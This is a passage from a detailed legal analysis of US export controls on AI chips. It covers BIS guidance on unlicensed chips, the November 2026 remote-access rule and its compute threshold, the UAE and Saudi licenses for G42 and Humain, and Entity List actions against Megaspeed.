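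General Prohibition Ten lists all four activities. It also lists buying, selling, transferring and financing, but BIS left those out, so a bank asked to lend against the chips cannot rely on this sentence. The law firm Baker McKenzie says in *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that the passage seems to give relief from General Prohibition Ten. BIS did not define "bona fide operators" and, as Holland & Knight (2026) noted, gave no timeline.

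BIS appears to believe that it could order these data centers to stop using chips that someone shipped without a required license. "Until further notice" suggests that permission might end, and BIS would have little reason to reassure operators about storage and disposal unless it had General Prohibition Ten in mind. BIS would not need a new power to stop the use of these chips, because the prohibition applies without an order once an operator has the necessary knowledge.

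Read more cautiously, "because of this guidance" may mean only that the document created no new duty to stop and did not change any duty under General Prohibition Ten. BIS promised not to "pursue enforcement actions" against people who tested Ascend chips, but it made no such promise here. An operator that knows its chips arrived unlawfully would be safer with individual permission under § 764.5(g), which is explicit about its legal effect. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* calls the passage a "limited temporary reprieve" and suggests that BIS's reference to voluntary self-disclosure may be a sign of closer enforcement.

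The other inference, that BIS could have insisted that companies stop using the chips but chose not to, also seems likely, although BIS gave no reasons. Its 2025 announcement had added to the confusion, so punishing companies that had misread it would have looked unfair. An immediate stop could also have disrupted data centers and customers that had nothing to do with the original sale. The contrast with the Ascend guidance suggests that policy played a large part in the decision. Discouraging the use of Huawei's chips helps American chipmakers, whereas shutting down American chips abroad would give foreign buyers a reason to choose other suppliers.

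Both inferences assume that there were violations to overlook. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Trump administration officials disputed whether any gap in the controls had existed. If the license requirement had always applied, unlicensed sales were violations and BIS was being lenient. If BIS had in effect suspended the requirement, sellers could argue that they had done nothing wrong, and their customers would have had little need for a reprieve. Lawyers quoted by Liu (2026), in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, saw the document as more a clarification than a new restriction, which is closer to BIS's own position. The dispute continues. In the November 2026 remote-access rule, BIS took a position on the legal status of earlier deployments serving Chinese customers, which Morrison Foerster calls "contestable."

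The sharpest criticism came from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a research institute in Washington. FDD objected in *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) that companies that had bought chips without a license could keep running them, and that BIS had announced no new checks to keep chipmakers' products from reaching Chinese subsidiaries in other countries. It called for a congressional investigation and urged the Commerce Department to start revoking Chinese companies' access to the chips.

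The objection has merit, because under the reprieve a company could keep benefiting from a sale that BIS regarded as needing a license. But FDD reads too much into the guidance when it treats it as an admission that such sales took place. BIS mentioned only that it had received questions, and FDD acknowledges that nobody knows how many chips were involved. It is also uncertain whether a Chinese-owned company that bought its own chips without a license would count as a "bona fide" operator.

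BIS has no license to revoke for chips that arrived without one, but it could withdraw the reprieve without amending a regulation. Operators that knew of a violation would then need BIS's permission to keep running their machines, and American suppliers that knew of it would need permission to service them.

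## When does a new user, purpose or customer require a new license?

A revocation does not stop an operator from running lawfully delivered chips as before, but selling them or putting them to a new purpose is an in-country transfer under § 734.16 of the EAR. BIS can therefore regulate a sale even if the chips stay where they are.

A transfer needs a license only if some other provision requires one because of the country, the new user or the new use. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are both in group D:4, so transfers of advanced chips within either country generally need a license. The same is now true within Malaysia and the other four countries that BIS added in November 2026, unless the exemption for US-owned companies applies. In Germany, one company can usually sell its AI servers to another without asking BIS, but the seller would need a license if, for example, the buyer had a Chinese parent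 company or was on the Entity List.

After a revocation, an operator that wants to use the chips for a new purpose, or to serve a new user or customer, may have to apply for a new license from the agency that revoked the earlier one.

### Four changes at a data center

Suppose the owner of a data center in Riyadh sells its servers to another Saudi company, which then runs them. This is clearly a transfer, because the end user has changed. If the buyer instead purchased the company that owns the servers, that company would still run the same machines for the same customers, and only its shareholders would change.

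Buying a company's shares is probably not in itself a transfer of its chips, though this is arguable. BIS often looks to a company's ultimate parent when deciding whether a transaction needs a license, but a share sale may involve no export, reexport or transfer to license. This would be of limited help to a Chinese buyer, because redirecting the chips to its own work would probably change their end use. Suppliers would also need a license to send the company more advanced chips.

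A state takeover raises the same distinction. The EAR count governments as "persons", so a ministry that seizes the servers and runs them is a new end user, and the seizure is a transfer. If the state takes only the shares, or orders the company to reserve some capacity for public agencies, the end user arguably stays the same, although the end use may change. A government that has seized a data center is unlikely to apply for a US license, and the former operator could reasonably argue that it transferred nothing. BIS would have more influence over foreign suppliers, since General Prohibition Ten forbids them to service the machines once they know about an unlicensed transfer.

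A change of tenant is the most difficult case, because "tenant" can mean several things. In a colocation center, customers rent floor space and bring their own servers. If one customer leaves with its servers and another moves in, nobody has transferred the first customer's chips, but if the departing customer sells its servers to the new one, that is a transfer. In an ordinary cloud service, the operator keeps control of the servers and sells computing time, so BIS has traditionally viewed the operator as the end user, however often its customers change. A long lease that gives one customer exclusive control of whole machines falls between these cases, and BIS could reasonably argue that the customer has become the end user.

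A switch from commercial to military work can be a transfer even if the operator stays the same. A company that stops renting a cluster to banks and uses it to train targeting software for the army has clearly made one. The case is less clear when the defense ministry joins a hundred other customers and runs its payroll on the same cloud. The original license may help settle the question, because it covers only the end uses listed in the application. "Commercial cloud services" could plausibly include payroll but not targeting.

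In the UAE or Saudi Arabia, the switch to targeting software would generally need a license because of the country alone. In Germany, the switch would still be a transfer, but the German army could probably use the chips without BIS's permission, because the EAR's military end-use rules apply to particular countries, including China and Russia, rather than to all armies.

### Renting out computing power before November 2026

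BIS long held that a company could rent out computing power without exporting anything. It said so in a January 2009 advisory opinion, a written answer to a question about how the EAR apply, and reaffirmed the position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that a cloud customer receives the results of a computation, but no chip, software or controlled technology. It similarly found no export when foreigners used software on an American server but could not download it.

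This became a serious gap once BIS began to restrict AI chips. From November 2023, suppliers needed a license to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's data center in Malaysia. BIS gave a Chinese cloud provider abroad as an example in the regulation. But a Malaysian company could buy the same chips and rent them to that same Chinese company. When BIS finally acted, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, said that China had been exploiting such loopholes "for years" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)).

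In May 2025 BIS narrowed the gap with a policy statement on AI training for companies headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country. BIS said an operator's switch to such training may be an in-country transfer, but it did not declare that renting out computing power was an export.

The policy was narrow, however. It relied on existing controls on weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence, so it applied only when someone knew the model would serve one of those purposes. A cloud company could still train an ordinary commercial chatbot for a Chinese customer. The policy also covered only training, not running a trained model.

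The Remote Access Security Act, a bill proposed in Congress, would bring remote access itself under export controls (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, March 2026). A court could take the bill as a sign that ECRA does not already cover remote access, although legislators often propose bills to clarify unclear law. BIS largely avoided the question in its November 2026 rule by continuing to regulate the chip rather than its rental.

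### The November 2026 rule

Under § 744.24, anyone who exports, reexports or transfers an advanced chip needs a license if they know it is going to a data center where companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau will have access to more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate TPP. BIS (2026) said in its announcement that it was aligning controls on remote access with those on physical shipments, and that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule.

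The rule is much broader than the 2025 policy. It covers running models as well as training them, and it applies even if nobody knows of a military purpose. Access can be "direct or indirect", so an operator cannot avoid the rule by renting to a middleman that it knows will resell the capacity to a Chinese developer. Morrison Foerster says companies cannot rely on the usual allowance for small amounts of American content when someone in the supply chain knows of the prohibited use. In that case, putting American chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid the rule.

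Whether a license is required depends on what the seller or operator knows at the time of the transaction. A supplier that honestly believes a Thai data center will serve only Thai customers does not violate § 744.24 if the operator signs a large Chinese customer a year later. But BIS states that when a data center "starts providing" significant computing power to such customers after the original export, "the owner, operator" or other party making the transfer needs a license.

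This applies even to a holder that had nothing to do with the original sale. Suppose a Malaysian company bought used Nvidia H100 chips from a bankrupt startup. Even if the company has never dealt with an American exporter or seen an export license, it needs a license before it gives a Chinese developer access above the threshold. BIS can therefore restrict future uses of chips for which it never issued a license that it could revoke.

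Wiley concludes that BIS has considerably narrowed its older position on cloud services but has not entirely abandoned it. In principle, renting out computing power is still not an export. That does little to help foreign operators, because taking on a large Chinese customer now counts as changing what the chips are for. But if a data center in Texas rents chips to the same Chinese developer, Section 744.24 does not seem to cover the rental. Nobody has exported the chips, and an in-country transfer can happen only in a foreign country.

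BIS expects data center operators to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. This could be difficult when a customer is a recently formed company in Singapore with investors in several countries. Under the EAR's definition of knowledge, an operator cannot protect itself by avoiding the question.

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online retailers and social media companies use, because it did not consider them the same threat to national security. A Chinese-owned video app can therefore use thousands of rented chips to choose what its viewers see next. If the company used those chips to train a general-purpose language model, the exemption would no longer apply and the operator would need a license. The same hardware can do both jobs, so the operator has to know what its customer is running. Cloud companies often don't monitor their customers'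 workloads that closely, and some customers would object if they did.

### How many chips reach the threshold?

A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. BIS uses the speed for ordinary "dense" calculations, not the higher figure that chipmakers advertise for calculations that skip zeros. License applicants calculate aggregate TPP by adding up the TPP of each chip, according to an August 2026 copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile.

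Nvidia's published specifications give the following results for the H100 and for two versions of Blackwell, the generation that followed it.

| Chip | Peak dense speed at 8 bits (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| H100 (SXM version) | 1,979 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Blackwell chip in a GB200 system | 5,000 | 40,000 | 301 |

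An official figure is consistent with the H100 calculation. In its January 2026 rule on exports to China, BIS treated Nvidia's H200 as having a TPP below 21,000, so an operator would need at least 572 of them to exceed the threshold. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same peak speed, so the actual number is also 758.

That many H100s would fill about 95 standard eight-chip servers. GB200 chips usually come in racks of 72, so four racks for Chinese customers would stay under the threshold and a fifth would exceed it. These are small installations by 2026 standards, and the rule will affect many operators that have never hosted training for a leading model.

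The threshold still leaves room for serious work, because TPP measures a chip's speed rather than how long a customer uses it. An operator could rent 757 H100s to a Chinese company for a year without reaching the threshold, but would exceed it by renting out 1,000 for a day. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 with about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed for this kind of work but slower connections between chips. At that rate, 757 H100s could do the same training in about five months.

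According to Morrison Foerster, BIS counts "linked data centers" together, so operators cannot stay under the threshold by dividing chips among them. The term means facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data over a network as a unified whole. A company that serves Chinese customers with 400 H100s in Singapore and another 400 across the border in Johor exceeds the threshold if the two sites are linked. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power they provide to Chinese and other D:5 customers from the rest.

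An operator with several smaller Chinese customers would be wise to add their computing power together too. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to access for "an entity" in one place and to computing power for "companies" in others. Counting each customer separately would let an operator host any number of Chinese developers as long as none of them rented more than 757 H100s, which is hard to reconcile with the rule's purpose.

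These numbers may change. BIS issued the regulation as an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment. Comments are open until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up sites as key issues for companies to raise.

### Operators that already had Chinese customers

Section 744.24(b)(3) covers data centers that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese or other D:5 companies before BIS published the rule. To continue, they must obtain a license within 90 days of the effective date, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reported this as a simple deadline for getting a license. The wording is less straightforward, and it is not obvious what an operator violates if it does nothing.

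The word "must" suggests a legal duty. Under § 764.2(a), failing to do something the EAR require is a violation, so BIS could argue that an operator that keeps serving its Chinese customers after February 17 without a license is subject to ordinary penalties.

The operator may not have done anything that BIS normally licenses. If it has rented the same chips to the same Chinese company for the same work since 2025, neither the end use nor the end user has changed since the rule took effect. There is then no export, reexport or transfer, which are the transactions in items that ECRA mainly authorizes BIS to control. BIS could cite its power to take other actions necessary to carry out the statute, but it would be using that power to require a license for continuing a service.

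BIS also describes the consequences differently for new and existing customers. If a data center starts serving a large Chinese customer after the original export, BIS says only that the responsible party "will be required to obtain a license." For existing customers, it adds the alternative of future restrictions. That addition would be strange if BIS thought it could simply fine an operator that missed the deadline.

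The provision is therefore probably best read as a threat to restrict future supply, even though BIS worded it partly as a duty. An operator that tested this reading would take a considerable risk, because a court might give more weight to the word "must". The threat also has to go beyond refusing to license new chips for the same Chinese customers, since suppliers already need a license for those under the main part of § 744.24. BIS could also restrict supplies for the operator's other customers, for instance by putting the operator on the Entity List.

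An operator has a strong reason to apply for a new license if it hopes to buy the next generation of Nvidia chips. It has much less to lose by not applying if it already has all the hardware it needs and expects to rely on its Chinese contracts for income until the machines wear out.

Even an operator that ignores the deadline cannot safely expand the service. If it reassigns 500 more chips from its local customers to the Chinese company, it changes those chips' end use and appears to need a license under the ordinary rule. It is less clear whether replacing one Chinese customer with another requires a license. The operator could argue that the chips' end use has not changed, while BIS could argue that the data center has started providing computing power to a new company.

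The timetable is also tight. An operator has to "obtain" a license within 90 days, not just apply for one, and BIS considers these applications case by case. Under § 750.4 of the EAR, BIS generally has up to 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, and it can pause that period in some circumstances. An operator that applied in December could therefore miss the deadline through no fault of its own. The exemption for recommender systems should free some operators from the requirement, because BIS mentions it immediately after the 90-day requirement and does not limit it to new customers.

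### Were the earlier deployments lawful?

BIS's position on earlier remote-access deployments, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable, also matters to these operators. If BIS considers an earlier deployment unlawful, General Prohibition Ten could affect the operator's right to keep using the chips, regardless of the outcome of its application for a new license.

The best argument for BIS begins with the wording of the 2023 requirement, which applied to chips going to most countries "for an entity" whose headquarters or parent company was in China or another D:5 country. Suppose a Malaysian company ordered 5,000 chips only because a Chinese developer had agreed to rent all of them for five years. BIS could argue that those chips were "for" the Chinese developer from the beginning, even though the Malaysian company owned them.

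But BIS had said since 2009 that providing computing power to a customer was not subject to the EAR, and companies planned their businesses accordingly. Wiley states that before the November rule, US export controls did not bar data centers from giving remote access to customers in places where exporting the chips themselves would have required a license. BIS also describes § 744.24 as "a logical extension of existing controls", but it would have had little to extend if those controls already covered these deployments.

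The operators seem to have the better argument for ordinary cloud services, where many customers share the machines and come and go. BIS has a stronger case against a data center built for one Chinese tenant, especially if the tenant chose the hardware or paid for it in advance. It would also have a good case if a Chinese company secretly controlled the supposed buyer, because the chips would then have needed a license under the 2023 requirement regardless of who used them remotely.

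The AI Diffusion Rule makes it harder to judge when a new license is required. In January 2025 it moved the requirement for the most powerful chips out of § 744.23, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains, so BIS cannot rely as easily on the words "for an entity" for chips sold after that.

The law firm Pillsbury, discussing a decision by the Government Accountability Office (Congress's audit agency), concluded that the rule remained "legally in effect" even while BIS declined to enforce it. If so, even a Malaysian company with no Chinese customers might have received its chips in breach of the worldwide license requirement, unless an exception applied. BIS would find it very hard to justify punishing a company for relying on its public promise not to enforce the rule. But that promise was not a license, and the November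 rescission did not clearly make earlier shipments lawful.

This puts operators with existing Chinese customers in an awkward position before February 17. To apply for a license under § 744.24(b)(3), they have to tell BIS whom they serve and with how many chips, and BIS may think some of those arrangements were unlawful from the start.

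## What do the UAE and Saudi authorizations allow Washington to withdraw?

In November 2025, the United States approved sales of AI chips to G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, which Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Less than eight months later, BIS stopped requiring licenses for shipments to G42 but still required them for shipments to Humain. The change probably reduced Washington's control over the chips G42 already had.

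The 35,000-chip limit applies to computing power, Bloomberg Law's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) reported, so a company could presumably buy more chips if it chose weaker ones. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, called the initial sale modest because a one-gigawatt data center would need roughly 500,000 chips. At that ratio, 35,000 chips would draw about 70 megawatts. The US and UAE governments plan a five-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, starting with one gigawatt, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). BIS was in a strong position when it set the terms of the first sale because the UAE still wanted many more American chips.

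Commerce made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and promised to monitor compliance. It did not say what the companies had to secure or report, and it did not name the license holders, who may be the sellers rather than G42 and Humain. BIS was still "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements" when Commerce announced the approvals, which suggests that the details were not final. The Middle East Institute called the requirements a "vague mandate" and urged Commerce to publish them so that chipmakers and data center operators would know what to build for.

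### Why the conditions are secret

Section 1761(h) of ECRA bars the government from releasing license applications, licenses and related information to the public, even under the Freedom of Information Act. The Commerce Secretary may release this information, including the Gulf requirements, after deciding that doing so is in the national interest. The chair or ranking member of a congressional committee with jurisdiction can also request it, but the committee may not publish confidential material unless its full membership decides that withholding it is contrary to the national interest.

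These limits apply to the government, so companies can usually describe their own licenses. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described the company's UAE licenses in November 2025. Under licenses from the Biden administration, Microsoft had accumulated chips there equivalent to 21,500 of Nvidia's A100, a 2020 model. In September 2025 the Trump administration approved GB300s equivalent to another 60,400 A100s. If Microsoft calculated these equivalents using total processing performance (TPP), G42's approval was more than three times as large as Microsoft's approvals combined. Smith wrote that Microsoft had worked hard to meet the licenses' cybersecurity and national security conditions, but he did not publish those conditions.

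The secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge what a revocation would change. A bank that lends against G42's servers cannot look up which obligations came with them and has to rely on what G42 discloses. BIS could also revoke Humain's license without announcing it. For the UAE, by contrast, BIS now publishes a list of the companies that need no license, and it would have to amend that list publicly to remove one.

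### The UAE rule of July 10, 2026

Until July 2026, the UAE and Saudi Arabia were both in country group D:4, so sending advanced chips to either country required a license. BIS then moved the UAE to A:5, a favored group, while Saudi Arabia remains in D:4. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, linked the decision to the UAE's growing role in US strategy toward Iran.

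Joining Country Group A:5 would normally have ended the UAE's country-based license requirement for AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept the requirement but exempted the approved entities in *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* (2026). UAE government agencies qualify, including the armed forces, but state-owned corporations and government contractors do not. BIS also named G42, its cloud business Core42, and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

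The American companies' approval extends to their subsidiaries. G42's entry mentions only one subsidiary, G42 Cloud Technology, so a supplier shipping chips to another should not assume that the other subsidiary qualifies. Steptoe points out that G42 and Core42 also cannot use License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization. The American companies can, and BIS expects them to use it for data center equipment such as thermal imaging cameras. G42 may therefore need a license for some of its data center's security cameras, even though it does not need one for the chips.

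The exemption applies only if the ultimate consignee and all end users are on the list. If the UAE's defense ministry bought servers and handed them to a state-owned company to run, the handover would need a license. BIS also said in the Federal Register that listing a company does not override the end-use and end-user controls in Part 744 of the EAR. G42 would therefore still need a license to buy chips for a data center that it knew would serve Chinese companies above the threshold in § 744.24. That threshold is equivalent to less than 1 percent of G42's original 35,000 chips.

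The supplement contains no security or reporting conditions for AI chips, no right for BIS to inspect the data centers, and no procedure for removing a company. BIS has that inspection right under the validated end-user program.

An individual license would give BIS more room to negotiate with MGX, an Abu Dhabi company that invests in AI. BIS promised to review applications involving MGX favorably but left it off the list, so suppliers still need a license, and BIS can attach conditions to it. BIS could also drop that policy without amending the supplement.

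Neither the supplement nor BIS's explanation of the rule mentions chips that had already arrived. BIS did not say whether the conditions on those chips would continue, or what would happen to the chips if BIS later removed their owner from the list.

### What G42 has to do by April 6, 2027

G42's and Core42's approvals expire on April 6, 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, "absent subsequent notice by BIS". BIS explained in its introduction to the rule that the companies would have to apply again if they failed to "become U.S. companies" by then. BIS set no such deadline for the UAE government or the American companies.

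Morgan Lewis notes that BIS did not define what becoming a US company means. Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* takes it to mean moving G42's headquarters to the United States. This reading is reasonable because BIS describes the American companies on the list as "U.S.-headquartered". But BIS might also want G42 to reincorporate in the United States or bring in more American owners. A real move would give Washington a parent company within its jurisdiction, which may be the purpose of the requirement.

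It is also unclear whether becoming a US company would preserve the approvals. Covington reads the rule as ending them unless the companies become American. But the supplement does not mention that option, and under its text only a notice from BIS prevents expiry. Moving its headquarters to the US would not automatically put G42 among the approved American companies either, because BIS lists those by name.

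If G42 remains an Emirati company, it has to request an advisory opinion. The Commerce Secretary then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser, and BIS has another five days to tell the applicant. G42 could apply as late as March 2 and still expect an answer by April 6, if both deadlines were met. BIS would then have to publish a notice or amend the list. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026) notes that the rule does not specify what an applicant must submit, and recommends describing its compliance program and intended uses.

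ECRA's confidentiality rule covers requests for advisory opinions as well as license applications, so G42's suppliers may not know whether it has applied unless G42 tells them. A supplier with a large order due in April has good reason to ask.

### Did the November rule end the UAE requirement by accident?

The expiry date matters only if unlisted companies in the UAE still need licenses. Whether they do was clear in July 2026 but became less clear in November because of how BIS had drafted the UAE rule.

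The EAR place the most powerful AI chips, including the GB300, under 3A090.a and weaker ones under 3A090.b. When BIS moved the UAE to its new country group, it amended the license requirement for the weaker chips to name the UAE. It left the text for the most powerful chips unchanged and, as Baker McKenzie notes, explained in the rule's introduction that it was relying on the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement, which was still in the regulations.

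In November BIS rescinded that worldwide requirement. Morrison Foerster describes its replacement as covering groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, plus five countries that BIS added, including Malaysia. The UAE is not one of the five, and it left D:4 in July. If the new text covers only those destinations and no end-use or end-user control applies, any company in the UAE could receive GB300s without a license, while weaker chips would still require one.

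BIS almost certainly did not intend this. Its summary of the rule describes the requirement for the five countries as being "in addition to the current license requirements", and BIS was then enforcing the UAE requirement. But the summary does not mention the UAE, and a supplier's duty depends on the wording of the amended § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A). BIS could correct an omission quickly.

Such an omission would also affect chips that had already arrived. Section 750.7(i) ends license conditions once an item no longer needs a license, so even unlisted companies in the UAE could argue that BIS had released them from the conditions on their most powerful chips. Even if BIS did preserve the requirement, the November rule changed G42's position by adding § 744.24, which still applies to listed companies.

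### Do the 2025 conditions still bind G42?

The conditions on the chips G42 received under its 2025 approval probably ended on July 10, 2026. From that date, suppliers could send G42 the same chips without a license, which is the situation § 750.7(i) describes. BIS did not preserve the old conditions in the UAE rule or add new ones to G42's entry. If the conditions did end then, G42 had to meet the "rigorous" requirements as license conditions for less than eight months.

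BIS could object that § 750.7(i) refers to items rather than companies. GB300s generally still needed a license in the UAE after July 10, since BIS had exempted only certain recipients. But § 750.7(i) also ends conditions when an item becomes eligible for a license exception, and many exceptions depend on who receives the item. Nothing in the regulation suggests that a change for one recipient should count for less when it removes the need for authorization altogether.

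BIS would have a better argument if the license named an unlisted G42 subsidiary as an end user. Chips for that subsidiary would still have needed a license after July 10, so the conditions on them would have continued. The same could be true if G42 had received the chips for a joint venture with a state-owned company. The license is secret, so only the parties and the government can check whether it covers either case.

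### Promises outside the license

G42 may have made other commitments that did not end with the license conditions. BIS was still discussing the requirements with G42 when Commerce announced the approval, and it could have put some of them in a separate security agreement. Section 750.7(i) covers only license conditions, so such an agreement could remain in force. It would be harder to enforce, because BIS can penalize violations of the EAR and of licenses and orders issued under them, and breaking a side agreement is not obviously such a violation. If G42 broke one, BIS could more easily refuse the company's next application than fine it.

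G42 may also have to tell BIS when its earlier statements stop being true. Suppose it wrote in a license application that it screened every customer for Chinese ownership. Once the license conditions ended, G42 might be free to stop screening, but BIS could argue that it still had to report the change under § 764.2(g)(2). G42 could reply that a change cannot be material to a license that nobody needs anymore.

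Private companies could hold G42 to other promises. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, the two companies announced a binding agreement on the secure and responsible use of AI, with assurances to both governments. A chip supplier could also write security duties into its sales contract and keep them there whether or not BIS requires them. But these commitments would help Washington only if Microsoft or the supplier was willing to enforce them. The UAE's assurances to the United States bind its government, which would have to impose them on G42 through Emirati law or its influence over the company.

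G42 probably has a stronger reason to keep its safeguards than any of these promises. It has to make a request to BIS before April 2027, and BIS considers an applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record" when it decides whom to list. A company that dropped its safeguards in July 2026 would have trouble explaining this in an application the following March. Morgan Lewis reports that some UAE companies have developed detailed compliance frameworks for earlier authorizations, and expects these to influence what US officials want from other companies in the region.

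### Could the old conditions return?

If G42's approval expires, its suppliers will need licenses again. BIS would also have a stronger argument than usual that the old conditions return, because it gave the approval a published end date and G42 could hardly claim that it expected to be free of those conditions permanently.

Still, the conditions probably would not return. BIS gave the approval an expiry date but did not mention any effect on older chips. G42 would also have a good argument that it lacked fair notice if BIS tried to penalize it for breaking a duty that had lapsed nine months earlier and that no published rule had restored.

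Even if BIS won this argument, it would regain control over only some of the chips, because those that suppliers shipped without a license after July 10, 2026, never had license conditions to restore. BIS would then have to supervise part of G42's equipment under the 2025 terms but not identical servers nearby.

BIS could avoid the problem by extending G42's approval only if G42 agreed to report on every advanced chip it owned. This would work best before April 6, while G42 still has an approval to lose.

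### April 7, 2027

Suppose that on April 7, 2027, G42 is running 70,000 advanced chips in the UAE. It received 20,000 under a license before July 10, 2026, and has received 50,000 without one since. BIS has given no notice, G42 has not become a US company, and the November rule preserved the UAE license requirement. The table compares G42 with Microsoft, which remains on the list, and Humain, which still has a valid license in Saudi Arabia.

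| Chips | May the owner keep running them? | Can suppliers deliver more? | Would selling them to an unlisted local company need a license? | Do license conditions apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42's 20,000 | Yes | Only with a new license | Yes | Probably not |
| G42's 50,000 | Yes | Only with a new license | Yes | No |
| Microsoft's in the UAE | Yes | Yes, without a license | Yes | Probably not |
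| Humain's in Saudi Arabia | Yes | Yes, within the terms of its license | Yes | Yes |

G42 can keep running all 70,000 chips because the list determines who may "receive" them without a license. The expiry stops suppliers from sending more, but it does not make earlier deliveries violations and so does not trigger General Prohibition Ten. G42 can also keep renting computing time to its existing customers and take on new ones for ordinary cloud services, as long as it stays within the limits on Chinese and other D:5 customers.

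Technicians can still repair the machines, but the supplier will need a license to send a replacement for a failed GB300 unless an exception applies, such as the one for one-for-one replacement parts. Any spares G42 bought before April 6 would postpone this problem.

G42 would have less freedom to move servers between companies. Through April 6, it can pass them to Core42 without a license because both companies are on the list. On April 7, neither is, and transferring a server's use from one company to the other would be an in-country transfer that needs a license. G42 therefore has good reason to decide before then which company will run each machine.

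A change of purpose, such as switching 10,000 chips from a public chatbot to military work, could also require a license. For the chips G42 received under a license, BIS could check the uses listed in the application. There is no application for the 50,000 chips that arrived without a license, so BIS would have to establish how G42 had been using them before the change.

G42 could still sell its chips to some buyers without asking BIS. The UAE's defense ministry and Microsoft's local subsidiary would remain on the list, so G42 could transfer servers to either, as long as no unlisted company was also an end user. It could probably also ship them to a German company with no Chinese parent. Washington would have stopped new supplies to G42 without forcing it to keep or give up the chips it already had.

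The expiry might not stop the planned cluster in Abu Dhabi from growing either. Under plans the companies announced in May 2025, G42 is building the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. Both American companies are on the list, so suppliers could keep sending chips for their use. G42 could provide the building and power without becoming an end user. But if it also controlled some of the machines, shipments for those machines would need a license, because every end user has to be on the list.

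### Why Humain's license gives Washington more control

Microsoft's approval has no expiry date, so nothing changes for it on April 7. The conditions on chips that Microsoft received under earlier licenses probably ended in July 2026, for the same reason as G42's. BIS would have less reason to worry about that, because Microsoft is an American company and most of its business is within reach of American law.

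After April 6, Microsoft could still rent ordinary cloud services to G42, but a long lease of a whole cluster might make G42 the new end user. Microsoft would then need a license because G42 was no longer on the list.

Humain's chips are subject to closer control than G42's, although the two companies began with approvals of the same size. Saudi Arabia is still in D:4, and the July rule contains no exemption for Saudi companies, so § 750.7(i) has not released Humain from whatever security and reporting conditions came with its license. If Humain breaches them, BIS can penalize it, and General Prohibition Ten might make it unlawful to keep using the chips.

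If BIS revoked Humain's license after 20,000 of the 35,000 chips had arrived, Humain could keep running those 20,000, probably under the license's existing conditions. G42's conditions, by contrast, had probably ended months before its approval expired.

A false statement in a license application would also affect a larger share of Humain's chips than of G42's. If the applicant for Humain's license had lied about who would use the chips, the license would be void from the start and all 20,000 chips would have arrived unlawfully. The same is true of the 20,000 that G42 received under its own license. But there is no license to void for G42's other 50,000 chips, so BIS would have to show that those shipments broke some other rule, for instance because a supplier knew an unlisted company was going to use them.

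Saudi Arabia may want the same treatment as the UAE. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to be the template if Washington considers similar arrangements elsewhere. Copying the rule for Humain without changes would probably also end the conditions on Humain's existing chips. To avoid this, BIS could write security and reporting duties into Humain's entry on the list and expressly apply them to chips that had already arrived.

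## What can the Entity List and denial orders do to a running data center?

Revoking a license stops shipments under that license, but the operator may still be able to buy parts, software and repairs from other suppliers. BIS can cut off most of these by acting against the operator directly. It can add the operator to the Entity List, so that new shipments to it need licenses that BIS usually refuses, or issue a denial order, which also bars others from servicing much of the equipment the operator already has. BIS can take either step even if the chips arrived without a license.

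On November 23, 2026, BIS added Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company with a great deal of installed hardware, to the Entity List. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia equipment through its affiliates by November 2025. BIS also listed Megaspeed's parent, four subsidiaries in Malaysia and Thailand, and a Singapore company owned by Alibaba. It cited a "significant risk" that the listed companies would divert chips to unauthorized users. *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that BIS did not find that any of them had done so.

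### What an Entity List entry covers

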